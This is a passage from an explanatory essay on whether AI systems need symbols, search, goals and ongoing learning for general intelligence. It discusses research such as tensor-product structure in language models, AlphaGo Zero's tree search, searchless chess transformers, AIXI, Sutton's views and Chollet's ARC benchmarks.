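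The variables weren't perfectly abstract, since the first two kinds of head also carried some information about the particular items. The models also used partly different heads for verbal analogies and letter patterns. So these models have something like a symbol system, but not a single general-purpose one.

Wessel has since found the same three stages in three families of models. According to *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, the stages are present even when the prompt contains no examples. Copying internal activity from a prompt with examples into one without them raised accuracy from 1 to 56 percent. The models therefore seem to be able to follow rules already, and to use the examples only to identify which rule applies.

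### Smolensky's products, found in trained networks

The most direct test of Smolensky's idea came in August 2026, from a team that included him. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary networks represent text as sums of filler-role products without anyone designing them to. They found such structure in seven language models, and examined OpenAI's GPT-OSS most closely, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. For each task they guessed the fillers and roles, then fitted an equation to the model's internal numbers:

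representation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here *f* and *r* are the lists of numbers for fillers and roles, and *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result. They then replaced the model's own representations of the input with the equation's output and ran the rest of the model. Its accuracy fell by less than 2.4 percentage points on every task.

They could also edit the model's representation of a sentence. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, this worked 90 percent of the time. The parts of such a sum evidently affect what this model does, though Fodor and McLaughlin had doubted that they could affect anything.

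In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticised networks that treat "John as lover" and "John as loved" as two unrelated items. In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues refitted their equation on data in which certain words never appeared in certain positions, then tested whether it could predict a network's representations when those words did appear there. If the network stored each pairing as a separate item, the equation's predictions would be no better than chance. They were much better than chance for nearly all the networks, although not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

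These results have limits. People chose the roles, the sentences and sums were simple, and the equation describes the representations without explaining how the model makes them. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant et al., 2025) found that recurrent networks developed graded variables for numbers, while shallow transformers learned a very different solution. Networks also still make mistakes that systematicity should prevent. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may form the right structure only for combinations that appear in its training data.

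They think, as Smolensky did in 1988, that networks are almost, but not quite, symbol systems. One result supports this. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's representation of the full stop after it, and it got 71 percent of sentences exactly right. It got 96 percent when they gave it the equation's tidier version of the same representation, so the original contained the symbolic structure with noise added.

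### Built in, learned or kept outside

Researchers who agree that general intelligence needs symbols disagree about where the symbols should be. Some want to build them into the network, some expect them to form through training, and others would leave them outside, in programs and proof checkers that the network can use.

The case for building symbols into networks was strongest when networks couldn't work out "jump twice". It is hard to maintain now that researchers have found variables in models that nobody designed to have them. But efficiency may still be a reason to build symbols in. McCoy and colleagues accept that a network may need a built-in tendency towards symbols to learn as much as people do from as little text. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky et al., 2025) showed that a symbolic program can be translated directly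 into a transformer's weights, so it may be possible to give a network symbols before it starts to learn.

Symbols that a network learns in training are flexible but inexact. If editing one has the expected effect 90 percent of the time, that is good evidence of structure, but the same reliability would be unacceptable in a calculator. This inexactness is the main reason to keep some symbols outside the network, where an ordinary program can handle them exactly.

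### How AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof divide the work

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues published in January 2024, solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. One part of the system is a program that applies rules of geometry and algebra until it can deduce nothing more. The other is a small language model that suggests additions to the diagram.

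Suppose the problem is to prove that a triangle ABC has equal angles at B and C if the sides AB and AC are equal. The rule program gets stuck, so the language model adds a point D halfway between B and C. The rule program can then deduce that the triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. If the rule program got stuck again, the language model would add something else.

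The language model's suggestions can't make the proof wrong, even when they are useless, because the rule program makes every deduction. The rule program solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems alone and 25 with the language model, close to the average for a gold medallist. The language model had learned from 100 million theorems and proofs, all generated by computers.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, relies more on its neural network. It writes whole proofs in the language of Lean, a proof checker that mechanically tests whether each step is valid. It trained by reinforcement learning on a huge number of problems, and proofs that Lean accepted counted as successes. At that year's olympiad, it solved three of the six problems and a new version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated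 the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

Both camps claim these systems as support for their view. Marcus sees them as the neurosymbolic hybrids he had long recommended, which combine neural networks with symbols, and Google DeepMind itself called AlphaGeometry neuro-symbolic. AlphaGeometry couldn't prove anything without its rule program, but the hard problems also needed ideas, which came from a trained network. In AlphaProof, Lean checks steps but never suggests them, so its use is a weak reason to call the system a hybrid.

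The word "neurosymbolic" is too broad to help much in settling this. In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz listed six kinds of neurosymbolic system, and the loosest includes any network that takes in words and puts out words. By that standard, every language model is a hybrid. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, argues for a similar view on the grounds that language models can handle both sharp and fuzzy categories. It's more useful to ask which part of a system makes the exact steps and who built that part. People built the part of AlphaGeometry that makes them, while AlphaProof's network proposes them and a program that people built checks them. Neither system supports the fourth reading of "enough", since neither network built its own checker.

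In July 2025, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points at the olympiad, enough for gold, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language without Lean. So an outside symbol system isn't necessary to find proofs at that level. But it lets us trust a proof without trusting the network that wrote it, which matters more now that models write proofs too long for most people to check.

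### Constantin's concepts

The variables that Yang and colleagues found come close to concepts in Constantin's sense, which stay the same when the raw data change. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a head's output whether a prompt followed the ABA or the ABB pattern, then tested it on prompts made of completely different items. It was right more than 98 percent of the time. The model's rule also holds for any A and any B, though it is about the simplest rule of that kind.

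Constantin's claim that networks form no concepts is therefore false of these models, but it may have been true of the networks she knew. The GPT-2 models, which came out two years after her essay, did badly on the same patterns, and Yang and colleagues found no good evidence of symbol abstraction heads in them. Constantin had expected that forming concepts would require a conceptual breakthrough, but the models that succeeded are transformers like GPT-2, mostly larger and trained on far more text.

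## Search and goals

Rules and variables help a system work out what follows from a step, but not which step to take. People often propose adding search and a goal to make that choice. Search generates possible moves and compares their consequences, and the goal determines which consequences count as better. Game programs are a good place to test both, because researchers can switch off a program's search and measure how much worse it plays.

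### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its neural network, which takes a board position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

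The program could simply play the most probable move. Instead, it runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations by repeating three steps, 1,600 times per move during training:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest score, then the reply with the highest score, and so on until the search reaches a position it hasn't evaluated.
2. **Evaluate.** Run the network once on that position to get its value and its move probabilities.
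3. **Back up.** Add one to the visit count of every move on the path, and include the new value in each move's average.

The score of a move is

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

- *Q* is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through this move.
- *P* is the probability that the network gave the move.
- *N* is the number of times the search has tried the move, and "total visits" is the same count for all moves from this position.
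- *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

Suppose the search has made 100 visits to three moves, and *c* is 1:

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 59 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 10 / 60 = 0.100 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.3 | 39 | 0.55 | 0.3 × 10 / 40 = 0.075 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.1 × 10 / 3 = 0.333 | **0.633** |

The search tries C next. C looks worst so far, but two visits are weak evidence. If this visit ends in an even position, with a value of 0, C's average drops to 0.20 and its score to about 0.45, so the search goes back to B. If it ends in a certain win, C's score rises to about 0.78 and the search keeps exploring it.

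When the time is up, the program plays the move with the most visits. The visit counts also train the network. After the visit to C, the three moves have 58, 39 and 3 percent of the visits, while the network had given them 60, 30 and 10 percent. Training moves the network's probabilities *p* towards the search's percentages *π*, and its value *v* towards the game's final result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the loss is

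loss = (z − v)² − Σ π × log p

The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better training data for the next network.

### Removing the search

After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero played a tournament against earlier versions of AlphaGo, with five seconds per move. Silver and colleagues also entered its neural network in the tournament without the search.

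| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Removing the search lowers AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating by 2,130 points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four. If we take the scale literally, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games.

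Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which had used search and 176 graphics chips to beat a professional. So a network can play Go very well by recognizing patterns in a single pass, and search makes it far better. But people wrote the search and programmed in the exact rules of the game, so the program could calculate what position each move would lead to.

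Search produces a similar gain in chess. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program whose rating rose from 1,658 with the network alone to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points.

These comparisons are slightly unfair because the networks were trained to guide a search. A network trained to play without one might play better.

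### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimates of Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that relies on search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each move and produced 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the transformer scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without considering any replies.

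In fast games against people on the website Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because nearly every game soon reaches a new one. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.3 percent of their starting positions were in its training data.

Its results against other programs were less impressive. These ratings come from a tournament among programs, so they aren't comparable with 2895:

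| Program | Network picks a move directly | Network scores each legal move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same kind | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | – | – | 2711 |

The transformer also had trouble finishing games. When several moves all seemed certain to win, it sometimes switched from one winning plan to another without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the "searchless" player did use a little search.

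The bigger complication is that search produced the training data. The experiment shows that a network can do in one pass much of what an engine does by searching many positions, but not that a network could have learned which moves were good without any earlier search.

A system can also learn to find good moves without search. In 2019, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions after learning by trial and error against itself, with no tree search in training or in play. The system needed an enormous amount of practice, but its win shows that a pattern recogniser can reach the top level of a complicated game if it is rewarded for winning.

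### Stronger networks and deeper mates

Later chess networks have improved on DeepMind's. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a transformer on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself using search. The transformer was rated 2374 when it picked a move in a single pass and 2466 when it scored each legal move, on a scale that puts DeepMind's network at 2299. With search added, the same network beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer chess cup. The best programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale.

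In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer "master" to "grandmaster" for these networks because they think the evidence doesn't support the higher title for any of them. The ratings come from fast online games or from matches between programs, and nobody has tested the networks in slow games, where human opponents have time to calculate.

They also measured how far ahead the Chessformer network can see in one pass, using positions in which the player can force checkmate:

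| Moves needed to force mate | Solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

We would expect a decline like this from a network with a fixed number of layers, though longer mates are probably harder to recognise for other reasons too. Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further by having it play itself without search. Its best version solved 81 percent of the mates in four, but gained only about 17 Elo points overall. Training it on puzzles alone raised its puzzle score even more but lowered its Elo rating by about 258 points, so skill at finding forced wins is only part of playing well.

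Recognition sometimes beats search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which one side was far behind but could set up a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break through. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still judged the game to be clearly won for the stronger side. A transformer recognised it as a probable draw in one pass and assigned a 93 percent probability to the only move that held the draw. None of the continuations Stockfish searched was long enough to show that the attack would never succeed.

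### Looking ahead inside the network

A network without a separate search program might still have learned to look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined this in Leela's network, using puzzles it solves correctly. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal numbers with 92 percent accuracy. Changing the numbers for that move's destination square had an unusually large effect on the network's choice, so the network was using this information. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play.

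This is good evidence for the third reading of "enough", since training produced the look-ahead without anyone designing it. But the network doesn't always follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles in which the middle layers had settled on the right move but the network output a different one. The right move was usually a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quieter move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal activity to weaken its bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. A tree search would also have helped, by following the sacrifice to the checkmate.

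A language model can also search by writing. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) compares two methods from Google DeepMind. In external search, a program builds the tree and the language model supplies the moves, the resulting positions and the evaluations. In internal search, the model itself writes out a tree of moves and then its choice. Both methods made the model much stronger, and it reached grandmaster level in chess while searching a number of positions closer to what a person would consider. Internal search needs only the model and its own text, which supports the second reading, although people had to train the model to write such trees.

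### From what is likely to what is best

Search compares consequences, but it needs a measure of which ones are better. In AlphaGo Zero, that measure is the result of the game. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. This network predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero's own network did, but within its first 24 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero became stronger than the player trained on human moves.

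Monroe and colleagues used one network design for two purposes. One version learned from games that the chess engine Leela had played with search, and it plays very strong chess. Another, Maia-3, uses the players' ratings to predict the moves people will make, which may be blunders when the player is a beginner. It predicts 57.1 percent of moves correctly.

It might seem that we could get good moves from such a predictor by asking what winners play. This doesn't quite work. Suppose 90 percent of players choose a safe move and win half their games, while 10 percent choose a bold move and win 90 percent of theirs. Out of 100 games, the safe move produces 45 wins and the bold move 9. So a winner probably played the safe move:

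P(safe | win) = 45 / (45 + 9) ≈ 83%

The bold move is still better, because P(win | bold) is 90 percent and P(win | safe) is 50 percent, assuming that the players who chose the bold move weren't simply stronger. To find it, we have to predict the result of each move and choose the move with the best result. A recogniser still makes the predictions. We have added a preference for winning and a comparison, which take very little code when there are only two moves.

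### Three parts of an ideal agent

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, combined prediction and choice in a theoretical agent called AIXI. At step *k* it chooses its action by a rule that we can write as

action = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The rule has three parts:

- **The predictor** is the last sum, Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)). It covers every computer program *q* that would have produced everything the agent has observed so far, given its actions, and would also produce the future it is considering. A program that is ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI therefore expects simple explanations to hold, but keeps all the others in play.
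- **The reward** is rₖ + … + rₘ, the total that the agent would receive from now until the last step, *m*.
- **The maximisation** is the alternating series of max and Σ. At each step the agent takes the best action, and it averages over what the world might do in response.

The predictor comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes as a solution to all "passive" prediction problems. In such problems, predictions don't affect what happens next, and even this ideal predictor doesn't choose actions.

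Suppose a football team is level with a few minutes left. Its analyst predicts that attacking will lead to a win 40 percent of the time and a defeat 60 percent of the time, while defending will certainly lead to a draw. In a league, a win earns three points and a draw one, so attacking is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points on average and defending is worth 1. But if the team only needs a draw to reach the next round, defending always succeeds and attacking succeeds 40 percent of the time. Attacking is therefore better in the league match and defending is better in the other, even though the analyst's predictions are the same.

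The maximisation is simple to describe but takes a lot of computation. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses at each step, there are 10 billion futures to consider after five steps. The predictor is even harder to compute, because no program can calculate its weights exactly, and this makes AIXI uncomputable.

AIXI separates prediction, maximisation and the goal, but a practical agent need not. AlphaGo Zero keeps them roughly separate, with a network that predicts, a search that maximises and a rule that determines the winner. The Dota 2 system combined them in a single network. It used a reward only during training, and the trained network turned observations into actions that tended to win.

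### Is reward enough?

Four reinforcement learning researchers, including Richard Sutton and AlphaGo's lead researcher David Silver, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward (Silver, Singh et al., 2021, *Reward is enough*). To avoid hunger, for example, a squirrel needs to see nuts, remember where it buried them and plan for winter. On this view, a sufficiently capable learner in a rich enough environment will acquire perception, memory and planning because they bring reward, so nobody has to build them in separately.

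This closely resembles the argument that predicting text well enough requires every other ability, and it has a similar gap. A single objective may reward many abilities without making them easy to learn. The result of a Go game comes after a couple of hundred moves and gives very little information about which of them were good. AlphaGo Zero's search gave much more by providing a training target for every position. So one of the most successful examples of learning from reward also relied on a search that people had designed.

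Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objected that the hypothesis is so vague it is almost meaningless, and that its supporters mostly point out that known solutions are consistent with it. This is a strong objection to using the hypothesis as an explanation, because we can describe almost any useful ability as bringing reward once we have seen it. The hypothesis is more useful as a research strategy, since a system that learns to plan without anyone building in a planner would be evidence for it.

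In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues objected to reducing reward to a single number. An animal needs both food and water, and no amount of food makes up for a lack of water. A single number can represent this, for instance by measuring only the less satisfied need. But an agent that learns only the combined number may have to learn again when its priorities change, whereas one that tracks food and water separately can reweigh them. This is an argument for a richer kind of reward, so reward remains central.

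### Sutton's objection to language models

In September 2025, Sutton, who had recently won the Turing Award, argued that language models are a dead end. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that language models don't have one (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*). He used the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

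Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't affect them or anything else. He also argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say. A model that imitates people can learn what they would say in a situation, but it can't find out whether saying it was a good idea.

This is a fair description of pretraining, in which a model's predictions have no effect on the text that comes next. Such a model can still do something useful towards a goal, because people write text for reasons, and imitating someone who is trying to win can produce winning moves. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained mainly to predict text, played chess at a rating of 1755 against other programs. But training a model to imitate people does little to make it play better than they do,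 as the Go network trained on human games showed.

Patel's better reply was that developers now add reinforcement learning. The models that won gold at the 2025 mathematical olympiad seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton partly agreed that such models are "in some way given that goal to find the proof". But he thought mathematics was a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world.

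Reinforcement learning answers much of the original objection. When a reasoning model trains on problems with checkable answers, its outputs can be right or wrong, and they determine its reward. When it works as an agent, its outputs also change what it sees next. A model that edits a program, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass is achieving a goal by McCarthy's definition.

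The model doesn't receive a reward while it does this for a user. Training has made it good at reaching goals of that kind, and the user's request supplies the particular goal. The Common Model of Cognition similarly keeps goals in working memory, without a separate component for them. General intelligence doesn't require a system to choose its tasks, though critics can object that these goals aren't the model's own. An employee who works towards someone else's goal is no less intelligent.

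Reward is harder to supply when nobody can check the result quickly. Patel gave the example of founding a company, where success might take ten years. Sutton answered with the value function, which predicts the long-term result from the current situation. If taking a piece in chess raises the predicted chance of winning, that increase can serve as an immediate reward for the move. The same method could reward progress in building a company, but only if the predictions are good, and there are far fewer companies than chess games to learn from.

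Sutton repeated his view of goals in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and put the skilful use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". His claim there that no existing system learns a model of the world and then plans with it is too strong. DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the course of Go and Atari games without knowing the rules, and used those predictions to plan. Meta's V-JEPA 2 did something similar with a robot arm. Javed, Sutton's former student and his co-founder at Oak Lab, immediately offered a narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself. People can plan a trip as "fly to Edmonton" without predicting each second of the journey, but neither MuZero nor V-JEPA 2 plans at that level.

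## Learning new things after training

A system can plan well with what it knows and still be unable to learn more. A language model's weights normally stay the same after its developers release it, however many people use it, whereas a person in a new job keeps improving for months. Some researchers think this is the most important thing current systems lack. François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, goes further and defines intelligence as a kind of learning.

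### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. AlphaGo Zero needed 29 million games to get as good at Go as it did. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without the terms that weight the tasks and average over courses of training, his formula is

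intelligence = average over tasks of [ generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience) ]

- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of a good solution that the practice examples don't supply. It is zero if the simplest rule that fits the examples already solves the task.
- **Prior knowledge** is how much of the solution the system contained before it started.
- **Experience** is how much relevant information it received while learning.

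Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. Each learner's score is the difficulty divided by the sum of its prior knowledge and the experience it needs. The first needs 0.3 of experience and scores 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. The second needs 1.8, because it has to see much of the information repeatedly, and scores 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. The difference wouldn't matter to an employer until the job changed and the learner needed new skills.

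Chollet defines all three quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would perform the task, so nobody can calculate them exactly, just as nobody can run AIXI. The definition is more useful for designing tests, because it implies that a fair test should use tasks nobody could have practised and require only knowledge everyone has.

### An ARC puzzle

Chollet published such a test with the paper and called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is a small invented example with two pairs:

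```
   input          output

. . . . .      . . . . .
   . # # # .      . # # # .
   . # . # .      . # o # .
   . # # # .      . # # # .
   . . . . .      . . . . .

   # # # . .      # # # . .
   # . # . .      # o # . .
   # # # . .      # # # . .
   . . . . .      . . . . .
   . . # # .      . . # # .
```

The rule could be "mark the middle of the grid" if there were only the first pair, but the second pair excludes that. Most people would say the rule is to fill enclosed spaces. Real puzzles have up to ten colours and grids of up to 30 × 30 cells, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Solving them requires some basic knowledge of objects, counting, simple geometry and goals, which young children also have.

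Solim LeGris and colleagues gave the 800 public puzzles to more than 1,700 people. On average, people solved 76 percent of the easier set and 64 percent of the harder one. Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were solved by at least one person within three attempts.

### From 0 to 100 percent

Making language models larger barely helped at first. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7 percent with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024. ARC Prize later estimated that the larger run had cost about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent for $11.64 per puzzle.

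The version of o3 in that test had trained on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. The rules allowed this, but it makes it harder to know how much o3 learned from the few examples in each new puzzle.

ARC Prize has since released two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same kind of grids but more complicated rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games without instructions or a stated goal, so the player has to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning.

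| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% on average (harder public set) | 60% on average; at least two people solved every puzzle | People can solve every game |
| Early result for leading models | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | Under 5% (o3, 2025) | 0.51% (March 2026) |
| Later result | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | 91.25% (competition winner, December 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) |

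Yi-Chia Chen's entry had the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in a competition that bars internet access and limits computing power. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the previous year's winner scored 24.03 percent.

The 0.51 percent score on ARC-AGI-3 sounds worse than it was, because the score depends on how many actions a system takes. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the benchmark compares a system's action count on each level with that of people playing for the first time. At launch, the formula also squared the ratio of human to system actions. If a person completed a level in 10 actions and a system completed it in 100, the system scored (10/100)², or 1 percent, for that level.

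This penalty brings ARC-AGI-3 closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier tests were, because each action counts as experience. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. But Astra had already learned from far more text than any person has, and Chollet's measure also divides by prior knowledge. By his full measure, Astra could still be less intelligent than the people it beat.

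### Recognition or a search over programs

Chollet expected that solving ARC would require program synthesis, which means searching for a short program that turns each example input into its output. The best entry in the 2020 competition did this without a neural network, by trying combinations of hand-written operations, and scored about 20 percent on ARC-AGI-1. More recently, Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a purely symbolic search that scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and costs a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle.

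A network can also predict the output grid directly. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch only on ARC puzzles, including the solved examples in the test puzzles. It scored 44 percent on ARC-AGI-1, which is respectable for a recogniser trained without any text, but only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

In 2024, Wen-Ding Li, Keya Hu and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on the same puzzles, one to write programs and the other to predict the output grid directly. The two networks solved different puzzles, so together they solved more than either did alone. Writing programs worked better when a puzzle needed exact calculation or combined several ideas, while direct prediction worked better for fuzzier visual patterns.

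Chollet guessed that o3 was also searching over programs, in the form of chains of thought written in ordinary language. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this, and "search over programs" somewhat overstates what a model does when it writes down ideas and rejects some of them. The 2026 systems require less guesswork. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that scored 87.22 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard by writing programs, testing them on the examples and revising them. A language model proposes each program, and running the program shows whether it fits the examples. So the best systems combine pattern recognition with search, but the same pattern recogniser, the language model, generates the ideas and selects what to try next.

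In ARC-AGI-3, Astra invented a compact notation for recording the state of a game and planning moves. These notes are the symbolic world models that Marcus took as vindication, though he adds in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the key question is how robust the ability is. The games are small and follow exact rules, so the scores don't measure how robust it is.

### The right answer from the wrong rule

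The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has a more basic worry, that a system can give the right answer using a rule the puzzle's author didn't intend. In the invented puzzle above, "mark any gap that has a # on its left and right" fits both pairs as well as "fill enclosed spaces" does. A solver with this rule would pass a test on another small square but would also mark the inside of an open cup.

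In 2025 Mitchell and her colleagues tested several models on simpler ARC-style puzzles, asking for both an answer and the rule behind it. With text grids, o3 was about as accurate as people, but the rules it stated relied more often than people's on superficial features, such as the numbers that encode the colours. With grids as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, though they sometimes stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate their grasp of the rules with text grids and underestimate it with images.

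The rule a model states may not be the one it used. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried a 1 in an addition problem when it hadn't. A better check than asking the model is to change the puzzle so that the two rules give different answers, here by opening one side of the square. ARC-AGI-3 does some of this checking automatically, because a player with a wrong rule will usually see a prediction fail within a few moves.

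### Learning from the current text

All the language models in these tests learn each puzzle in context. As a transformer reads, it stores numbers for every token at every layer, and attention lets it use them when it processes later tokens. Three examples of a puzzle can therefore change the model's answer, but the software discards the stored numbers when the session ends, leaving the model unchanged.

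A model can learn a surprising amount after training from material it is given. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. But when Seth Aycock and colleagues tested the materials separately, they found that almost all the benefit came from patterns the models picked up from the translated examples, and very little from the explanations of grammar.

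Input length is another limit. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that models made poor use of facts in the middle of a long input. GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse with the relevant document in the middle than with no documents. Newer models can read much longer texts and use them better, but a few years of work would still produce more text than they can take in at once.

### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

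The alternative is to keep training the model's weights, which can sometimes teach it new things quickly. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) report that a model they were training on science exam questions seemed to memorise questions after seeing them once. The problem is that training a model on new material can make it lose some of what it learned before.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989. They taught a network to add one to single digits, then taught it to add two. After a few rounds of the new sums, it had lost nearly all the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a single unit with two weights is enough to show the cause:

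output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the unit has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5. Now we train it to output 1 for the input (1, 0) as well. The second input is 0, so gradient descent changes only the first weight, which rises from 0.5 to 1. The unit now gives the right output for the new input, but it outputs 1.5 for the old one. Weights of 1 and 0 would give the right output for both inputs, and training finds them if it alternates between the two examples, but training on the new example alone leaves the second weight at 0.5.

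Mixing old training examples with new ones prevents a model from forgetting what it learned before. But a language model is trained on trillions of tokens, and a developer can't retrain it on all of them each time a user corrects its tone.

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain solves the problem with two learning systems. The hippocampus quickly records individual events, using patterns of activity that overlap very little, so a new memory hardly disturbs an old one. During rest and sleep it replays these events to the cortex, which changes slowly and mixes new events with old ones. Recordings from rats support the idea of replay, since cells that fire together as a rat explores a place tend to fire together again while it sleeps. Henry Molaison's case also fits the proposal, since he kept his memories of events from long before his operation.

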